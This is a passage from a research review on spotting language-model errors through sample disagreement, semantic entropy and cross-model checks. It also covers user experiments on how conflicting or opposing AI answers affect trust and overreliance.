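Experiments that measure how a reversal affects whether users accept an answer are hard to find. Kim and colleagues come closest with a study of 16 people, but they do not report how many reversals participants saw, or what participants did when the model changed a right answer and when it changed a wrong one. The study therefore can't show whether reversals help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

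The few results it offers are mildly encouraging. The participant's final answer changed between rounds in three tasks, each time from wrong to right. In two of these, ChatGPT's answer also went from wrong to right. In the third, ChatGPT gave wrong answers in both rounds, but the participant found the right answer after several exchanges. However, 47 tasks are too few to rule out that reversals sometimes mislead people.

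Checking sources may have helped more than asking again. Over the two rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT. They had checked sources in seven of these cases. In the other four, ChatGPT gave no sources, and participants found the answer in other ways, such as asking repeatedly about one piece of information.

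## How well disagreement across samples predicts error

When a user asks again in the same chat, the first answer and the user's objection both influence the reply. Software can avoid this by drawing several samples and comparing them, which requires no outside facts and doesn't depend on the user noticing anything.

### Turning samples into a measure

The simplest way to use several sampled answers to a question is to return the most common one. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 and called it self-consistency. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, points out that its purpose was to raise accuracy. Developers only later started using the share of samples that agree to estimate how likely the answer is to be right.

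Counting votes is easy when the answer is a letter or a number, but a paragraph can be partly right and can put the same fact in many ways. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) therefore looks for individual sentences that are likely to be false. It draws several more responses and measures how much they disagree. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), the idea is that responses vary less when the model has the relevant knowledge. In Mündler and colleagues' more direct detector, a model writes a second sentence for the same place in a text, and a model then judges whether the two sentences contradict each other.

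Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a measure of how widely the meanings of the samples are spread. It takes three steps:

1. Draw ten answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together as answers to a question about France's capital. A second language model makes these judgements.
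3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread.

If *p*ᵢ is the probability that an answer falls in group *i*, the formula is

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where the sum runs over all the groups. The full version calculates *p*ᵢ from the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens. A simpler version uses the fraction of samples in each group, which works even when a company doesn't disclose those probabilities, and it performed about as well.

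In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model is asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If seven of ten samples gave the first answer and three the second, the semantic entropy would be −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and about 2.30 if all ten were different.

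Mistakes in the grouping step can create false alarms. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The software put these in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer.

### Why a split is a warning

Disagreement predicts error largely because it shows which questions are hard for the model. Suppose a model answers a set of questions with two possible answers each. On half of them, it is right 95% of the time, and on the other half, 55% of the time. The software draws three independent samples for each question and takes the majority answer.

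| Questions | A single response is right | All three samples agree | Majority is right when all three agree | Majority is right when they split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier half | 95% | 86% | nearly 100% | 95% |
| Harder half | 55% | 26% | 65% | 55% |
| All | 75% | 56% | 92% | 61% |

Over the whole set, the majority answer is right in 92% of unanimous cases and 61% of split ones, so a split signals a higher risk of error. But within each half of the set, the majority answer after a split is right exactly as often as a single response. If a response is right with probability *p*, the chance of two right samples and one wrong one is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and the chance of two wrong and one right is 3*p*(1 − *p*)². Dividing the first by their sum gives *p*, the chance that the majority is right after a split. The dissenting sample cancels one of the other two, so the user learns no more from three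 split samples than from one response.

For questions of equal difficulty, then, the majority answer after a split is right as often as the model usually is. In the mixed set, a split lowers the chance of a right answer from 75% to 61% only because 84% of the splits come from the harder half. A user who took the other option after every split would be right in only 39% of those cases.

Small numbers of samples also exaggerate agreement. On the harder questions in this example, the model favours the right answer by only 55 to 45, but the majority answer gets an average of 75% of the three votes. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, call this the winner's curse. It arises because the same samples are used both to choose the answer and to measure its support. They suggest choosing the answer with one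 batch of samples and measuring its share of the votes in another. In most tests across five leading commercial models, this gave a better estimate of accuracy than the models' stated confidence.

### Scores on real questions

Researchers usually score these measures by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A measure no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. In the three-sample example, just separating unanimous cases from split ones would score 0.72.

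In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and question sets. A version that treated different wordings as different answers scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698. The models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now several generations old.

In *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026), semantic entropy scored between 0.817 and 0.851 on trivia questions for seven models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the words of a response are under the model, scored higher for all seven (0.876 to 0.895). It needs only one response, but it also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold.

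*BEACON* (2026) reports much lower scores on its own benchmark, 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for approximations of SelfCheckGPT. The paper promotes a rival method that combines 31 features and scored up to 0.825, so its authors had little reason to make the older methods perform as well as possible. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares 24 methods that need only a model's output. No method was best in every condition, but those that combined several signals did well in most.

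Unlike an AUROC, Ding's data show how far a user can trust an answer on which the samples agree. In his study, 53 people from a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The questions included GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. Ding then ran a smaller check on three Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 questions. The table shows how often the majority answer was wrong, first on all GPQA questions and then on those where at least 80% of the samples agreed.

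| Model | Wrong on all questions | Wrong when at least 80% of samples agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% |

For GPT-4.1, strong agreement hardly changed the odds of an error. It occurred in 77% of cases, compared with 62% for GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions. Strong agreement was a better sign of a correct answer for Sonnet 4.6 than for Opus 4.7, but 48 questions are too few to put much weight on the difference.

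In all of Ding's comparisons of GPT-4.1 models, including those on competition mathematics, agreement correlated weakly with correctness, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In a separate comparison, asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step lowered its error rate when agreement was high from 39% to 28%.

These error rates may be somewhat too high as a general guide. The runners wrote their own prompts, and Ding notes that a minority of the GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key. The questions were also extremely difficult. On easier questions, more answers would be right overall, so a larger share of the unanimous answers would be right too.

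### Wrong answers that every sample repeats

Unanimous answers can be wrong mainly because a model will repeat an error it has learned, such as a common misconception, in nearly every sample. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call *confabulations*, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They state that it does not help with errors the model learned from its training data.

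Suppose that in the three-sample example, the model has learned a falsehood on 10% of the questions and answers those correctly only 5% of the time, while the other 90% are still half easier and half harder questions. The majority answer would then be right in 78% of unanimous cases instead of 92%, and in 59% of split cases instead of 61%. More samples would not solve the problem. With ten, a unanimous answer would be right 82% of the time, compared with 99.9% without the learned falsehoods.

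In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy distinguishes wrong answers from right ones on trivia and science questions. They counted an error as consistent if the model's most probable response and 15 samples all gave the same wrong answer. On four models, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 when the errors were inconsistent and between 0.36 and 0.54 when they were consistent.

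The second result follows almost by definition, since the researchers had selected wrong answers that did not vary across samples. Some right answers did vary, which made them look more suspicious than the wrong ones, so semantic entropy often scored below 0.5. The more informative finding is that other methods also did worse on consistent errors. These included classifiers that the researchers had trained to recognise errors from the model's internal activity.

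Consistent errors are more common with some models and questions than with others. Ding counted GPQA questions on which at least 80% of samples agreed and at most 30% were right, for every runner who tried the question. GPT-4.1 met this condition on 28% of questions and GPT-4.1 mini on 14%. At a rate like GPT-4.1's, a warning system based on disagreement would miss far too many errors, but GPT-4.1 was wrong about half the time on this question set.

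Some of this consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 kept choosing the same content on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Varying the order can therefore reveal instability that repeating the same question does not. But it may not separate right answers from wrong ones any better, because accuracy also fell after shuffling (from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1).

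*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested a wider kind of consistency, whether models apply the same concept in the same way across related prompts. In a medical case study, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' scores on standard tests.

In long responses, an early error can make later errors more consistent across samples. If a model has just written that someone studied in Edinburgh, most continuations will fit Edinburgh, even if the person never went there. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims that directly followed it. For four small Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, which were nearly four times as common as the first ones. This is a single-author preprint from a company,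 and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on large commercial models. But the result fits the finding that a model asked again in the same chat tends to repeat its first answer.

### Whether newer models' errors are more consistent

Most of the available comparisons are between smaller and larger models, not older and newer ones, and their results are mixed. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). On trivia and school-level science questions, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

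Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found the same on easy questions but not on hard ones. They divided each model's error into the part due to always leaning towards the same wrong answer and the part due to variation between samples. On easy general-knowledge questions, the share due to variation fell as Qwen3 models got larger. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, although the researchers call this trend noisy.

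Reasoning length had a clearer effect than model size on how consistent errors were. Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models all made less consistent errors on questions where they reasoned for longer. Even on a single question, longer responses varied more than shorter ones, with about the same accuracy. This suggests that disagreement should be a better warning of error on problems that need long reasoning than on factual questions that a model answers immediately.

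Ding's results seem to conflict with this, because GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini on very hard questions without being more accurate. Part of the explanation may be that GPT-4.1 does not reason at length before answering. Hägele and colleagues also changed the worked examples in the prompt from one sample to the next, which adds variation that repeating the same question would not produce.

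None of this shows whether errors in general have become more or less consistent over time. For the short factual questions used in most experiments with users, the evidence leans towards errors having become more consistent.

### Asking a different model

A second model may not have learned the same falsehoods as the first. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. To make use of this difference, they trained a classifier on a second model's internal activity while it processed the first model's answer. For consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, adding Llama 3.1-70B raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879, and smaller second models helped less.

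Other studies find that models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies.

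These results are compatible with the 9.6%. Tan and colleagues counted all of Qwen's consistent errors, including those on questions that the larger Llama model got right or answered differently from sample to sample. Kim, Garg and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and a multiple-choice question has few wrong answers. A second model will often disagree with the first model's mistake, but if it is also wrong, it is quite likely to give the same wrong answer.

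A vote between models can therefore be worse than using the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. So when the best model was wrong, another model was right about five times out of six, but it was hard to know which one to believe.

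Disagreement between models may work better as a warning than as a way to choose an answer. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that this disagreement separated wrong answers from right ones most strongly when the first model's own samples agreed, which is when sampling one model gives no warning. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a check that takes less computation. It calculates the probability that the second model assigns to the first model's answer, without having the second model write its own, and a very low probability means the answer is likely wrong.

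Comparing answers with a second model doesn't reveal an error when both models have learned the same falsehood. In Ding's check, GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions, and on 10 of those they gave the same wrong answer. All four models he compared, from two companies, were wrong on 6 of the 46.

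## Two or three answers shown side by side

Users can notice disagreements between two or three responses by reading them, without calculating semantic entropy. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) found that people who saw conflicting passages thought less of the AI and, by one analysis, understood the passages better. The paper's data on whether people followed the AI's answer are less encouraging.

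### How pairs of responses differ

The researchers first looked at how ChatGPT's responses to the same question vary. They took 20 questions from TruthfulQA, a test set built around common misconceptions, and put each one to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) twice in September 2023. They followed one response by rephrasing the question, and the other by asking whether the answer was correct. Comparing the two first responses with each other, and each with its follow-up, gave 60 pairs. Five of the authors sorted the differences into five types:

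- **Main answer:** one response names China as the large country that spent the most on international tourism, and the other names the United States.
- **Detail volume:** both responses give the same answer and share two details, but one adds that ethical and practical problems count against raising a chimpanzee as a human child.
- **Detail content:** both explain why Americans drink so much coffee, but one describes a morning ritual and the other a substitute for British tea during the American Revolution.
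- **Detail expansion:** both mention that gluten-free products often lack certain nutrients, but one adds that they may contain extra sugar and fat.
- **Paraphrasing:** both give the same answer and details in different words.

Lee and colleagues call all five types inconsistencies, but only the first necessarily involves statements that cannot all be true. Paraphrasing was the most common type. The researchers do not report how many of the 60 pairs gave different main answers, and that number would be a poor guide to ordinary use anyway, because they chose questions likely to produce mistakes. Two thirds of the pairs consisted of a response and a follow-up, so some conflicts may have been reversals rather than disagreement across samples.

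### One question about Nobel laureates

For the main experiment, Lee and colleagues asked 252 people in the United States and the United Kingdom which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The researchers give the answer as the United Kingdom, which only about 20% of people in a pilot knew or guessed.

Participants first gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it. They then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant called Infomigo, each naming either the UK or Germany. The researchers used all 14 possible sequences (2 with one passage, 4 with two and 8 with three) and randomly assigned 18 people to each. Participants were not allowed to search for information. After reading, they answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale.

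To get the passages, the researchers asked ChatGPT the question repeatedly until it produced one response naming the UK and one naming Germany. They then edited the two so that the details matched, with praise for British universities and research institutions in one and for German ones in the other. ChatGPT paraphrased each passage to make two more versions.

This editing left few differences between the passages besides the answer, but it also removed clues that readers might have used to choose between them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the contradictory responses each contained a true detail that pointed to the right answer. Readers of the Nobel passages who knew nothing about the subject had little to judge by except which answer came first and which appeared more often. Some participants said they chose the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent, but neither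 quality indicated that the passage was right.

### Lower ratings and a doubtful gain in comprehension

In a regression that adjusted for other differences, conflicting passages lowered participants' ratings of the AI by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23). The drop was similar with two passages (0.18) and with three (0.13). One participant wrote, "You can't trust it to give you a real answer". Others thought the reasoning still seemed sound, or that the AI had become confused.

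In the same kind of regression, conflict raised comprehension scores by 0.13 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.20). When the researchers analysed the two displays separately, conflict raised scores by 0.11 with two passages and had no significant effect with three. They suggest that comparing two passages was hard enough to make people read carefully, but that three overloaded them.

The comprehension score was the share of three questions that a participant got right, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the participant caught an error. The first question was which country has the most laureates, the second was about a detail that varied with the passage's main answer, and the third was about a detail that was the same in every passage. Someone could understand a passage about Germany and still get the first question wrong, or get the third right without noticing any conflict. The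 estimated effect was largest on the first question (0.24), smaller on the second (0.15) and not significant on the third.

It is also unclear whether conflict caused the gain. Two passages conflict only when exactly one of them is right. The regression for two passages included whether they conflicted and how many were right. But "conflicting" and "one right" describe the same participants, so the regression can't separate the effect of seeing a conflict from the effect of having one right passage instead of none. People could plausibly answer better after reading one right and one wrong passage than after reading two wrong ones.

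With three passages, the two effects can be separated, because a right majority can be unanimous or split. The researchers found no significant effect in that case. In both the consistent and the conflicting groups, half of the passages were right on average, and half of the participants read a wrong passage first. The groups are therefore fairly easy to compare without a regression, and their average comprehension scores were similar.

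### The drop was the same for right and wrong answers

The switch fractions are more relevant to overreliance. Lee and colleagues counted how many of the participants who started with a different answer switched to the one that most passages gave. The pooled figures in the table below are calculated from their counts, which they report separately for each kind of display.

| What participants read | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong |
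|---|---|---|
| One passage | 11 of 12 (92%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Two or three passages that agreed | 25 of 26 (96%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Three passages, one of which disagreed | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Almost everyone followed the AI when its passages agreed, even when it was wrong. A conflicting passage reduced switching to a wrong answer from 94% to 69% and switching to a right answer from 96% to 71%. Participants thus became equally reluctant to follow right and wrong answers, though Lee and colleagues suggest that conflicting passages could encourage people to examine the output critically instead of just following it.

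The counts are too small to show that the two drops are equal. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be as large as about 30 points in either direction, so the study could have missed a useful ability among participants to tell right answers from wrong ones. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, the drop for right answers is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ .02), while the drop for wrong answers could well be (p ≈ .17). The evidence that a dissenting passage led participants away from right answers is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that it led them away from wrong ones.

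The two columns also describe different groups of people. Everyone in the wrong-majority column had started with the right answer. The column excludes people who switched from one wrong answer to another, such as from France to Germany, although they had also followed the AI to a wrong answer. When the passages were split, everyone in this column saw one that supported their initial answer. Participants in the right-majority column had started with any wrong answer, so a dissenting passage naming Germany supported only those who had started with Germany. A fairer test would give both groups the same support.

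The experiment has no switch fractions for people who saw one passage naming the UK and one naming Germany, because neither answer had a majority. It therefore does not measure whether conflict between passages reduced overreliance, though the researchers recommend showing two passages.

### First answers and majorities

The order of the passages affected which answer people gave. If the first passage was wrong, participants scored 0.25 standard deviations lower on the question about the main answer, after adjusting for the other factors. For example, someone who read the wrong passage, about Germany, before the one about the UK was more likely to get the answer wrong than someone who read the same passages in the reverse order. The researchers assumed that participants read from left to right.

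With three passages, many participants seem to have chosen the answer that appeared most often. One wrote, "I was confident because Germany came out twice out of the three passages." Lee and colleagues suggest that such participants ignored a right answer when it was in the minority. With two passages, there was no majority to follow, so participants had to decide another way. One noticed that a passage agreed with their original answer and took that as a sign that the answer might be correct.

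Counting votes makes some sense, since a majority of samples is often right. But as the calculation with three samples showed, a two-to-one majority is no more reliable than a single response when questions are equally difficult. Participants were somewhat cautious about a split majority. About 70% switched to its answer, compared with 14 of the 15 who disagreed with a single passage.

A larger set of responses can contain a clear majority for the wrong answer. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 people one GPT-4 response to a question and two sets of ten. One question was a puzzle about three women:

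- Keira, the eldest child in her family, has a brother.
- Clarissa, the youngest in hers, has one too.
- Olive, also a youngest child, has a sister.
- Which of them has an elder brother?

The correct answer to the puzzle is Clarissa. In one set of ten responses, eight opened by naming Keira and two by naming Clarissa. Some of the eight contradicted themselves, including one that began with Keira and concluded with Clarissa. A user who counted the opening answers would have chosen Keira, but could have solved the puzzle by reading the reasoning.

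Disagreement between the answers made some people more careful. One participant said that a single answer would have been easier to trust, but that a bunch of different answers suggested the model had "no idea what it's talking about". Another participant, on a different question, thought the variation showed the model was knowledgeable. On a question about the density of Jupiter and Saturn, where the main answer stayed the same, one participant said they wouldn't even check Google. That answer was right, but a wrong answer repeated consistently would have reassured them just as much.

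Questionnaire ratings of trust, workload and how human the model seemed did not differ significantly. With 19 people spread over four questions, only a large effect would have been easy to detect. Swoopes and colleagues did not measure whether seeing more responses led people to accept fewer wrong answers.

### What happens as the model gets more accurate

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, half the passages were wrong. To estimate the results with more accurate models, the researchers repeatedly resampled their data to simulate models that were right between 50% and 98% of the time. To simulate higher accuracy, they drew more participants who had seen correct passages and fewer who had seen wrong ones.

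At every level of accuracy, people who read two or three passages rated the AI lower than people who read one. The gap shrank as accuracy rose for people who read two passages, but changed little for those who read three. Two passages led to better comprehension than one did at every level of accuracy, and the improvement grew as accuracy rose. Three passages reduced comprehension, though the reduction approached zero as accuracy neared 100%.

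The growing advantage of two passages can't be due to people noticing more conflicts, because a more accurate model produces fewer of them. If each passage is right or wrong independently, two passages conflict 50% of the time when the model is right half the time, 18% when it is right 90% of the time, and about 4% when it is right 98% of the time. At 98%, both passages are right in about 96% of pairs, so the result there depends almost entirely on 18 people who read two right passages and 18 who read one. Those who read two may have benefited from reading the same facts twice, or the two groups may have differed by chance.

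That calculation leaves out consistent errors, which would make matching wrong answers more common. A second response would then give fewer useful warnings and more false reassurance.

Lee and colleagues recommend showing one response when a model is more than 90% accurate and two when it is less accurate. They argue that with an accurate model, a second response needlessly risks teaching the user something false. This is sensible, but the simulation did not identify 90% as a threshold. If anything, two passages had their largest advantage in comprehension above that level. The recommendation is also based on edited GPT-3.5 passages and a single question, whose answer most participants didn't know. The researchers acknowledge that even two responses might be hard to compare when a question requires logic or mathematics.

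### Later experiments with several AI advisers

Nobody appears to have repeated the Nobel experiment with current models. The closest later study is *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026). Each participant made 50 yes-or-no predictions of one kind, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again.

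The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that sort cases by a series of questions, rather than language models. GPT-4o wrote the explanations for their predictions. The researchers chose trees that were each right in 35 of the 50 cases. Participants read the advisers' predictions one after another and had to identify the facts each adviser had used, so they could not easily skip any of the predictions.

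The table shows how often participants switched to the majority answer of three advisers after starting with the opposite answer. The figures for wrong majorities are calculated from the share of initially right answers that participants kept.

| Prediction | Right majority, all three agreed | Right majority, one disagreed | Wrong majority, all three agreed | Wrong majority, one disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
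| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Second date | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

A dissenting adviser reduced switching to right majorities by 22 to 44 points and to wrong majorities by 33 to 39 points. The Nobel experiment found a similar pattern, but with far fewer decisions. The drop was larger for wrong answers in two of the three tasks, so participants may have had a slight ability to tell right majorities from wrong ones. But the researchers did not assign disagreement at random, and the cases on which advisers tended to agree may have differed from the others in ways that also affected participants.

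Final decisions were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the tasks, at about 74% instead of 71% for income and 68% instead of 64% for second dates. The difference for reoffending was not significant, and decisions with five advisers were not significantly more accurate than decisions with one on any task. Some of the benefit of three may have come simply from better advice, because the majority of three imperfect advisers is often more accurate than any one of them.

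This does not necessarily contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that three passages did worse than two, because Tsuchiya and Baba did not test two advisers, and their participants read short predictions instead of long passages. Their results with five advisers suggest that a close vote is hard to use. When the advisers split three to two, participants' final answers were no more accurate than their first ones on any task, and some participants found the disagreement confusing.

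People may also treat agreement as proof when it isn't. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the system's separate assessments based on each source. The researchers chose cases so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

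People who saw the assessments agree followed the advice more often, whether or not it was right, but seeing a conflict did not change people's decisions. Agreement was unrelated to accuracy in this experiment, so participants could not have used it to improve. With real samples, agreement usually is some evidence of accuracy, but people who respond to it this strongly will also be more easily persuaded by consistent errors. Conflict may have had no effect because participants could still fall back on the combined advice, which readers of two conflicting passages do not have.

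Letting users decide when to get another answer may help. In an experiment with 336 people, *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) tested the option to request a second opinion on an AI's judgement of whether a text was positive or negative. People who requested at least one may have relied less on wrong advice, without rejecting more right advice, than comparable people without this option. This happened only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI.

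The best evidence that people can learn to choose between conflicting answers comes from trivia tournaments. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced players in nine teams. In part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

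Teams switched 82% of the time when both systems gave the same right answer, but 45% of the time when the systems disagreed, even if one of them was right. When a team started with a wrong answer and one system gave the same answer, the team failed to adopt the other system's right answer 64.5% of the time. The same could happen to anyone who reads two conflicting responses and already believes the wrong one.

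Yet when the systems disagreed, teams got better at picking the right one, going from 27.1% of cases to 75.0% over the tournament. The confidence scores were little help, since choosing the more confident side when humans and AI disagreed was barely better than chance. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were more useful. Gor and colleagues did not randomly vary what teams saw, so the improvement could have had several causes. But the teams were knowledgeable people who discussed the answers and watched the same systems succeed and fail over many questions, whereas participants in the Nobel experiment had one question and no feedback.

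## Explanations written for opposing answers

Software can ask a model to argue for each possible answer to a question, so that users always see a case against the model's own answer. Sampling reveals a conflict only when the model happens to give different answers, so it misses errors that the model repeats in every sample. In principle, arguments for opposing answers could help users catch these errors.

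### Why the conflict itself is not a warning

In the earlier example with three samples, a split lowered the chance of a right answer from 75% to 61%, because splits came mainly from the harder questions. If the same model wrote opposing explanations for every question, users would see a conflict whether or not the model's own answer was right, so the chance that it was right would stay at 75%.

Opposing explanations can help only if readers compare their content and find the right side more convincing, so the wrong side has to be harder to argue. If a model defends both sides equally well, people who know nothing about the subject will choose correctly half the time, no matter how accurate the model is. If they choose correctly 70% of the time, they will do better than they would by accepting every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time, but worse than if that model were right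 80% of the time.

### Checking claims with one explanation or two

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers decide whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a collection that other crowdworkers had written from Wikipedia articles with the aim of fooling people. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true. There were five conditions, with 16 people in each:

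- the claim alone
- the claim with ten Wikipedia paragraphs found by search software
- the claim with a ChatGPT explanation that said whether it was true and why
- the claim with two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false
- the claim with both the ten paragraphs and the single explanation

ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote every explanation with the same ten paragraphs in its prompt. Its single explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table reports results for those claims separately from the rest, even for participants who never saw the single explanation.

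| What came with the claim | Participants correct when the single explanation was right | Participants correct when the single explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Search results | 79% | 54% |
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Opposing explanations | 73% | 56% |
| Search results and single explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read the single explanation accepted 65% of its wrong verdicts. People who read the opposing pair were correct 21 percentage points more often when the single explanation was wrong, but 14 points less often when it was right. Both differences were statistically significant.

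The gain is larger than the loss, but the loss applies more often because 78% of ChatGPT's verdicts were right. These rates imply that about 69% of decisions would be correct with the pair and 76% with the single explanation. The pair would lead to more correct decisions only if the model was right on less than 60% of the claims. ChatGPT's accuracy was 59.5% when it had no Wikipedia paragraphs to work from, though people might have reacted differently to those explanations.

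The pair of explanations did help people tell ChatGPT's right verdicts from its wrong ones. They sided with the right verdicts 73% of the time and the wrong ones 44% of the time, a gap of 29 points, compared with 22 points for the single explanation. But readers of the pair didn't know which verdict ChatGPT favoured. When they decided against that verdict, it was still right about 63% of the time, so they would have done better to follow it if they had known it.

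### Why the pair did not beat search results

People shown the pair were slightly less accurate than people shown search results when the single explanation was right (73% against 79%) and slightly more accurate when it was wrong (56% against 54%). Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 16 people per condition, only a large difference would have reached significance. By a rough calculation, the true difference in accuracy on claims that ChatGPT got wrong could be anything from 16 points lower with the pair to 20 points higher.

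There is also reason to expect little from the pair, since ChatGPT wrote both explanations from the same paragraphs that the search group read. It could select or misreport the evidence in them, but it had little to add. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. The supporting explanation repeated this rank, and the refuting one gave the correct rank, fifth. Both cited Wikipedia. A reader who didn't follow baseball couldn't tell which rank ChatGPT had made up, but someone with the right paragraph could have checked. The search results contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims.

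Si and colleagues analysed the reasons people gave for their decisions. The most common (41.8%) was that one side seemed more convincing. In another 26.9%, both explanations supported the same verdict. Sometimes ChatGPT called a claim true when asked to explain why it was false. Conflict between the explanations is normally uninformative because the model was asked to produce it, but a failure to produce it is a clue about the claim. Models that are better at arguing for any position will fail less often, so this clue may disappear as models improve.

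Weak arguments also helped. One true claim was that a single spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. To refute it, ChatGPT counted proposals for future missions as visits and cited Neptune's 14 known moons as evidence against "more than 13".

Readers of the single explanation also used its internal contradictions. When they reached the right verdict despite a wrong explanation, 40.7% of the reasons they gave were that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then stated both details as fact. If the reasons people gave are accurate, contradictions helped them reject about 14% of the wrong verdicts they saw.

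Flawed explanations also led people away from right verdicts, though less often. Wrong or poor reasoning in the explanation made up 25.0% of readers' reasons for rejecting right verdicts, which comes to about 3% of all the right verdicts they saw. Since right verdicts were much more common than wrong ones, flawed reasoning may have led people to reject about as many right answers as the number of errors that contradictions helped them avoid. The comparison is inexact because poor reasoning is a broader category than contradiction.

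The main disadvantage of search results was that they took longer. People spent an average of 2.5 minutes per claim with search results and 1.0 minute with the single explanation, and their overall accuracy was about the same.

### An objection from a second model

An explanation for the opposing answer can also come from a different model. In *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023), 178 participants judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had seen only the hotel's name and website. The models were simple text classifiers, not language models, and the explanations were highlighted words that supported the verdict.

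The researchers randomly assigned participants to four displays. One group saw only the first model's verdict, and another saw the verdict with the words that supported it. A third group also saw that "another model" had reached the opposite verdict, with that model's highlighted words. The fourth saw the first model's verdict with highlighted words for and against it. The first model was wrong on 8 of the 20 reviews.

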